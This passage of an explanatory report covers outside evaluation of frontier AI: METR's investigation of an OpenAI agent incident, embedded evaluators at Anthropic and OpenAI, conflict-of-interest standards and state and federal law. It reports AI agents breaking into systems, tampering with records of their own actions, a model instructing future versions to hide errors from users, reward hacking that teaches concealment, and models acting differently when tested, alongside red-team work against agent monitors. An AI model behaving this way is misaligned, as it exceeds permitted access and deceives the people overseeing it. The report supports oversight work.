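| 29 to 31 July | about 285 | 40 million |
| 5 to 6 August | about 285 | 180 million |
| 15 to 16 August | about 1,300 | 400 million |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. If the investigation had ended as planned, the investigators would have seen about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually reviewed, chosen by the company under investigation. They noted the gaps in their drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back and supplying nearly all the relevant records. The extra records changed their understanding. Until the third visit, for example, they thought a recurring word in the agents' messages meant a project stage, but it was usually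 the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, which gives the end date some outside support. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident.

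METR had just asked for outside investigators to be able to see training records and run the models involved, The Decoder reported. In this case, the investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, but not the main one, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could request data, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

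METR took no payment for the work, but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, equal to about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024. It spent the credits on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the transcripts because there was far too much text for three people. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been instances of Sol. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but acknowledged that they might not have noticed if it had.

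OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' confidential report to the company, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some numbers and some details of how the main model was trained and used. To help readers judge these cuts, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is useful because a company that removes secrets can't then easily hide that it removed something important.

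OpenAI's influence went beyond redactions. The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. In June, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change its tone.

METR relies on good relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote in a footnote that this "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stood by their substantive claims.

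This is the clearest evidence of how dependence on access can affect an evaluator's work. OpenAI didn't have to threaten anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because a developer can still decline to invite an evaluator back.

The report was still embarrassing for OpenAI. It described about 700 agents joining the attack and agents tampering with records of their own actions, so the investigators are unlikely to have hidden the main facts. But softer wording can affect how seriously readers take those facts, and nobody outside can compare the drafts. METR may even have judged correctly that a slightly gentler report would lead to more openness later. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, called the investigation "not exactly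 a complete study", partly because it relied on AI agents, a weakness METR had itself reported.

### How much access and time evaluators get

Few evaluators get as much as METR did in August. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outsiders often have limited access to the model, little information about it and days rather than weeks to test it. They sort access to the model into three levels:

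- Black-box access means question-and-answer access, which can include a version without safety training and the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data.
- White-box access gives a full view of the model's internal calculations and more freedom to change it.

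By these definitions, METR had a generous form of black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The type of access matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator could read the probability of that answer directly. White-box access can also uncover abilities that ordinary questions miss.

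More access also carries more risk. Outsiders can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a leak could help competitors or criminals. METR's *Updates* records that in 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for the information it holds. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can reduce the risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators use some of these methods remotely, or by having evaluators work on site.

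Outside evaluators often have little time, too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In that time they can run existing tests and find obvious problems. They usually can't build a test for the new model or rerun tests that failed, so they may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one because of a fault in the test.

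Developers have some reason to keep tests short. A longer test can delay a product and take up staff time, and the model may change so much in 20 days that the evaluator has tested a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues' paper is a proposal that draws on other researchers' findings. It gives good reasons to expect better results from more time or deeper access, but it doesn't estimate how much better or measure how often either would have changed an evaluator's conclusion.

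Work that isn't tied to a release can take longer. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reported new vulnerabilities at both companies. It also wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without human knowledge. The companies covered in the report had voluntarily supplied the models and private information, so a developer's cooperation doesn't always lead to findings that favor the developer.

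## The evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

An embedded evaluator is a third party that works inside a developer's company, usually for months, with access to its internal systems. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, working through a list of agreed questions. By late November, Anthropic had admitted a team from METR and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, on quite different terms.

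Until then, developers had mostly brought in outsiders after training, shortly before a model's public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An evaluator who arrives then is too late to prevent trouble with an unreleased model, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside help: independent evaluations of risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of its own methods, and experts trying out a model on tasks from their field. All three suit short, fixed-term assignments.

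### From two pledges to a dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to advance its models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day that his company would also bring in evaluators with access like an employee's. Both companies then had to define this access in contracts.

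Later that month, Anthropic announced that it was working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and checks that models behave as intended. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first evaluator drew much criticism, and that some critics mocked the idea that a consulting firm was qualified.

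Accenture also does business with Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. In February 2026 it was one of four consulting firms that signed multi-year partnerships to build OpenAI's products into their clients' systems (dpa-AFX, *OpenAI Expands Enterprise Partnerships With Top Consulting Firms*, 2026). Accenture therefore earns money when companies adopt OpenAI's models, while its subsidiary tests Anthropic's. It's hard to predict how this would influence a report, since a harsh one might help Accenture's OpenAI business and a friendly one might bring more work from Anthropic.

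Nobody certifies evaluators, so Anthropic had no list of qualified firms to choose from. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argued at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that the qualifications for each kind of evaluation need much more standardisation. Hugging Face has an interest in those standards because it was in talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

In mid-October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the two sides found this hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about a model's risks. For example, suppose a developer finds a cheaper design in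 which the model reasons in strings of numbers instead of readable text. The developer would want to keep this valuable design secret, but an evaluator would want to tell the public that staff could no longer catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms Anthropic published the next day met at least part of the proposal. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. METR's proposal and the press coverage may have helped, but the two sides may already have been close to agreement.

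### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They are not allowed access to customer data, legally privileged communications or model architecture.

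Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risk levels, incidents or the company's practices. It can only require METR to remove material in narrow categories fixed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement as a substitute for publishing everything, because some safety evidence could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish "reasoned conclusions" about it. It requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence partly means that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

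The freedom to publish doesn't apply to everyone. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar rights to publish.

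METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biology nonprofit, is in the lowest and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has promised to consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. Because Anthropic decides both whether to grant these and whether the review is published, SecureBio has a reason to please Anthropic during the review, whether or not Anthropic intends this.

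Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report on its research three weeks after announcing that redactions would be narrow. If those redactions fell within the agreed categories, even a short list of categories can hide much of what a reader needs.

Others doubted that a team of six could do the job. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison wasn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of procedure. He argued that six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents and would spend most of their time keeping up. John Strand, who owns another security firm,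 however, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

Krell is right about the volume, but auditors don't have to read everything if they can choose what to read. Suppose a company's agents complete a million work sessions, and the evaluators read 3,000 of them chosen at random. If they find no session in which the agent worked against its instructions, they can be 95% confident that such sessions make up less than about one in 1,000 of the total, since

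(1 − 1/1,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.05

Six people who each read ten sessions a day would finish the 3,000 in 50 working days. They still couldn't rule out several hundred bad sessions in the million, and they might fail to recognise a well-hidden one. The calculation holds only if the evaluators draw the sample themselves from a complete list. If the company selects the sessions, adding more evaluators wouldn't help them judge the rest.

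The size of the team weakens the comparison with banks, but a bigger weakness is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank examiner works for a regulator that the bank can't replace with one it likes better.

### Apollo Research at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research organisation Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under those terms, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under human control.

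Here is how Apollo's agreement compares with METR's at Anthropic, according to the parties' own accounts and press reports of them:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion |
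| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records relevant to the claims |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods, plus items withheld for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Talking to employees | Staff encouraged to share information | Only employees whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest names |
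| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies, but has accepted free computing | Apollo generally charges the market price; OpenAI supplies computing |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
| Right to say what is missing | Can publicly dispute redactions without revealing the content | Can explain how redactions and other limits affect its conclusions |

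Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch.

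The claim about training shows why an evaluator would want to be inside the company. During reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt at a task, and behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more common. If a model breaks one part of a program while repairing another, reports that everything works, and gets full marks because the grader missed the damage, training teaches it to conceal mistakes.

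Apollo could look for such cases because OpenAI is giving it records of training runs, including the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. Apollo can also question checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training, to see when a behaviour first appeared. An evaluator with only the finished model might catch it hiding a mistake but couldn't trace the habit to careless grading.

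John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, has pointed out that outsiders also need training records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. A model that learned the expected answers would pass without necessarily being safer. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, which is one reason the pilot also covers internal use.

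This claim about internal use is the hardest for Apollo to confirm, because examining part of the record can't show that something never happened. The calculation for 3,000 sessions would apply if Apollo could sample all internal use, but the agreement limits Apollo to particular models and periods. A clean result would therefore support a narrower claim than the one OpenAI would like to make.

### What Apollo may publish

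Apollo will publish two reports, the first on training and the second on the other three claims. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo for that reason.

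These safeguards depend on OpenAI's good faith. A record showing that a grader rewarded deception would embarrass OpenAI and reveal how its grading works, so OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the record as confidential. Apollo would keep its conclusion but might lose the example that would convince a sceptical reader.

Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the system for monitoring internal agents failed for two weeks in October. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds there. If it can't access those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the failure. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but even a careful reader might not learn what OpenAI hadn't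 confirmed.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee's remark over lunch may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. OpenAI also had legal reasons to be cautious about unconfirmed remarks. In the week of the announcement, California sued the company over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the rule also lets OpenAI confirm favourable remarks and stay silent about the rest, so Apollo's right to report a refusal is important.

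Apollo calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. This right is the best feature of the agreement, because it lets Apollo tell readers how much OpenAI's redactions matter, as METR did in its Hugging Face report. But Apollo can only describe the gaps it knows about, so its list of limitations would leave out an OpenAI training run that nobody had mentioned to it.

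Apollo has interests of its own. The web page announcing the pilot also invites readers to try Watcher, a product Apollo sells. Apollo has also done several joint studies with OpenAI, including tests of OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. If OpenAI used those methods on the models in the pilot, Apollo would partly be judging an approach it had helped to study. Its earlier work with OpenAI probably makes its team more competent and a little less detached.

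### The other three agreements

Mowshowitz's newsletter *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other agreements. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. METR can sample the model's checkpoints, records of its attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to retest OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

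METR is therefore embedded at both companies, but on different terms. Its team at Anthropic can explore most internal systems and follow up what it finds, while its team at OpenAI can examine one training run in depth and choose freely what to look for. The Anthropic team is more likely to find a problem that nobody had thought of, but the OpenAI team may be just as well equipped to determine whether that run taught a model to misbehave.

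Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training, looking for gaps and possible improvements. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he seems right. Helping OpenAI's researchers fix a model is useful for safety, but it is a different job from telling the public whether OpenAI's claims are true. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up a lot of money to stay separate, but its shareholders know that OpenAI may make another offer.

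### Whether the access is "employee-like"

In September, Altman pledged to give evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's announcement offers them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. It presents the programme as support for the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary document OpenAI signed in September, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz accepts that the agreements may well satisfy the Accord but concludes that they fall short of the pledge.

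The sharpest complaints concern access to staff. Evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees on a list that OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI's management before approaching anyone else. They also have no access to Slack, where staff talk informally. These details come from Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of reporting by NPR.

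Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that unrestricted interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can notice an odd entry in monitoring records, but she may need an engineer to tell her that the monitor was never connected to a particular system. An employee is unlikely to raise such a concern if a manager has to join the conversation. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees can approach METR's team as they would a colleague.

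Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the programme treats auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks and contradicts Altman's pledge. Because the investigators brought their requests to him, he knows better than most critics what outsiders need from OpenAI. Von Arx's colleagues at Nightingale warned in early December that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo holds that a truly independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including records that a developer might prefer to hide, and calls the pilot an ambitious first step.

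OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. She added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Although there was no settled standard, Anthropic had published its broader terms a month earlier, so OpenAI had at least one example of what a company could offer.

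The companies have serious reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, and within five weeks METR had indeed signed an agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic tries to limit the risk with binding confidentiality agreements and by walling off the METR team, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team sees. An evaluator that holds secrets from several laboratories is also an attractive target for thieves, and attackers went after METR's systems in 2026.

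These arguments justify some of the limits much better than others. A leaked architecture could save a competitor months of work, and an evaluator can usually judge a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture. Anthropic says it generally tries to share even architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check. It is much harder to see what trade secret OpenAI protects by having a manager take part when an evaluator approaches an unlisted employee. A signed confidentiality agreement would also cover private conversations. OpenAI can already redact confidential information from the reports, so limiting conversations mainly affects what the evaluators find out.

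"Employee-like" is also a loose standard. Large companies restrict their most valuable secrets to the staff who need them, so an ordinary employee might have less access than METR's team. An employee's position is valuable to an evaluator because it allows free exploration. An employee can read a discussion about an odd result, ask the person who wrote it, and follow the answer to another team. METR has most of this freedom at Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluators get deep access to material chosen in advance, which helps them answer questions that the two sides have already thought of.

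### AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators

Evaluators have tried to set standards for themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that describes its members as leading research organisations. In an open letter on the conditions under which embedded evaluators should operate, the Forum demanded, among other things, that developers "rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent".

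The Forum had already defined independence in AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio used when it complained of having too little time with Astra. AEF-1 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist for evaluators includes questions about specific conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

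In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned whether the Forum's members meet the demand in its letter. He mapped the connections between AI companies, charities and evaluators and found that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at Transluce. OpenAI's four evaluators are therefore less separate from one another than they might appear.

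People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He then published a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that evaluators can follow the standard and still have serious conflicts of interest. He imagines an evaluator who used to work for a developer and gave his shares to his sister. Their father has invested in the developer, and the father's charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the developer offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary. No specific question on the standard's checklist would reveal any of this.

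That is a fair test of the checklist but too harsh a test of AEF-1 as a whole, which also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts. An honest evaluator would have to mention the job offer under that requirement. But people can easily interpret general requirements in their own favour, so conflict-of-interest policies also include specific questions.

### Former jobs and job offers

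The checklist's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman found three cases that it missed:

- One of the people who assessed Anthropic's research for METR in November was in talks with the company about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI to join METR and contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show his earlier job.
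- Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people too well, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

The job talks are the most troubling of these, since their outcome still depended on Anthropic's goodwill during the work. But Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own report, and METR disclosed more than the standard required. The report also estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than the company had publicly acknowledged. This is some evidence that the job talks didn't soften the finding, although one person's influence on a team's report would be hard to detect.

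Other fields close this gap by counting recent interests as well as current ones. The scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant, and Bak-Coleman says that every policy he has read has a similar rule. He suspects that the Forum didn't look at these policies. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and around a third cite the Forum's own members. Asking evaluators about the past four years and about job offers would add a few lines to each report.

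A stricter rule would cause more trouble, because former employees know where a developer's problems are likely to be. American heart specialists use a compromise when they write treatment guidelines. Panel members with ties to a company affected by a recommendation may discuss it but can't vote on it. An evaluator could similarly let former OpenAI staff explain OpenAI's systems but leave the conclusions to colleagues.

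The heart specialists' rule also covers companies that make competing products. AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but Bak-Coleman notes that it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from doing so, although it requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, which reportedly tried to buy it first, and studies the internals of OpenAI's unreleased models. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the work. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire or learns anything from it.

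### Donors' shares and the next invitation

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. For example, a donor might own $1 billion of a developer's shares and give an evaluator $10 million. If the evaluator's report cut the value of the shares by a tenth, the donor would lose $100 million, ten times the grant. The evaluator's staff could know this without the donor telling them. A ban on donations from developers' employees, such as METR's, doesn't by itself cover a donor who only owns shares.

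Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies, and cites the Cochrane review of drug trials, which found more favourable results when the manufacturer paid. That evidence applies less strongly here, because the review measured direct sponsorship and a donor with shares has a less direct link. His map, which he acknowledges isn't exhaustive, shows connections but not influence. Many of these charities fund evaluators because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an evaluator that wants another grant might instead have a reason to report danger.

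Bak-Coleman's main concern is whether the public can trust evaluators with these connections, and he uses METR's own test to judge this. METR's policy tells its staff to write down the full details of any conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Applying the test to donors would require evaluators to know and publish what their donors own. Some donors would refuse to disclose this, and evaluators that rejected their money would have less to spend on testing.

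Disclosure would do much less about an evaluator's wish to be invited back, which Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address. Every evaluator who relies on a developer's permission has this conflict, as METR acknowledged in its Hugging Face report, so disclosing it doesn't help a reader tell a good report from a timid one. Apollo will have the same conflict at OpenAI. Its current agreement lasts four months, it hopes the pilot will lead to broader access, and it will write its two reports while OpenAI considers what comes next.

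## Laws and public institutes that test models or require outside tests

An evaluator has to worry about being invited back only if the developer can refuse to be tested. A law can remove that choice by letting a public body test models or by requiring developers to hire outside testers. The European Union has the power to test models, and Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors from 2028. American federal law does neither, although a bill in Congress would require outside audits. Even a developer that can't refuse a test may be able to choose and pay the tester and edit the published report.

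### The European Commission's right to test

Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

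The Commission can use this power for only two purposes. It can check whether a developer is following the Act if the developer's documents leave this unclear. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A flattering benchmark comparison, like the one in Google's Gemini launch, would probably not justify an evaluation.

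The Act doesn't oblige the Commission to publish its evaluations, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets. A European test could therefore satisfy the regulator while the public learns very little from it. Because so few evaluators can do the testing, the Commission will also often turn to the same ones as the developers, such as METR.

Developers can show that they follow the Act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Signatories with the most advanced models promise to bring in outside evaluators, whom they find and choose themselves, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search.

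The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and experts don't agree on what these are, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Two developers could therefore both comply with the code and produce results that nobody can compare.

### Government institutes that test by permission

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release, but neither can force a developer to hand one over. In May 2026 the newsletter Superintelligence reported that CAISI had signed pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Microsoft also signed a broader agreement with AISI on the day it signed with CAISI.

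Publicly funded institutes avoid one conflict of interest because they don't need fees from the companies they test. They still need those companies' permission, so a developer that disliked AISI's findings could let its agreement lapse.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI inside his department, and a House draft bill would give it a basis in law. Until Congress does that, a commerce secretary could presumably reorganise or close it. The department is also responsible for promoting American business, including the companies whose models CAISI tests.

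In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, slightly more than the 20 that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations and far more than the four that SecureBio got with Astra. But Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, describes the resulting framework as letting companies submit models "up to" 30 days before release, which would make 30 days the most the government can expect.

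The government drew up the framework's terms largely out of public view. Goryachev writes that the White House reviewed them with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. On 9 September, in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and others were still asking for the text. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the hacking skills that worry the government could help hackers. It's harder to see why the public can't know how long the tests last or what happens when a model fails one.

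Senators from both parties have proposed making government tests compulsory. In 2025, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test every model above a computing threshold before it went on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan that Maria Cantwell published in October 2026. Under the plan, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met federal standards before a release. Cantwell's party won the Senate in November, so she may chair the committee that handles such bills.

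### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred what the president called "self-policing". On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. It has four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
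2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure that staff act on them.

The company hires its own auditors, who report to its board, and none of the four layers involves publishing anything. The auditors assess the company's controls rather than what the model can do, so a company with excellent monitoring could pass even if its published test scores were misleading.

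Nobody can enforce the Accord. Another law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had since promised to hire the outside auditors by the end of the year, and that the committee overseeing the controls would meet by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are short and no authority yet certifies auditors in this field, so a company in a hurry will probably choose a firm it already knows.

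The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can demand records from developers. It is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Because the FTC normally handles deceptive advertising, it could in principle examine misleading claims about a model's capabilities, but the investigation followed the summer's break-ins and may never cover test scores.

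### Illinois, California and Connecticut

While Congress debates, states have passed several laws on independent verification organisations, which are bodies that a government recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues compare these laws.

Illinois has the strictest law. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo yearly third-party audits covering catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies. Developers therefore seem free to pick any firm they can defend as competent.

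California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognise organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. Organisations that want this status must get it by 2028, but developers do not have to use a recognised organisation. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois will thus require audits without keeping an official list of auditors, while California will have a list but won't require audits. The laws could work well together if developers hired California-approved auditors for their Illinois audits. But Illinois doesn't require them to, and a developer that wanted an easy audit would have a reason to choose a different auditor.

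Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against the state's standards. A company that passes gets "evidentiary support" in civil cases. For example, if a hospital's AI-based scheduling software gives an urgent case a low priority and the patient sues, the software's maker could cite the assessment as evidence that it had taken care.

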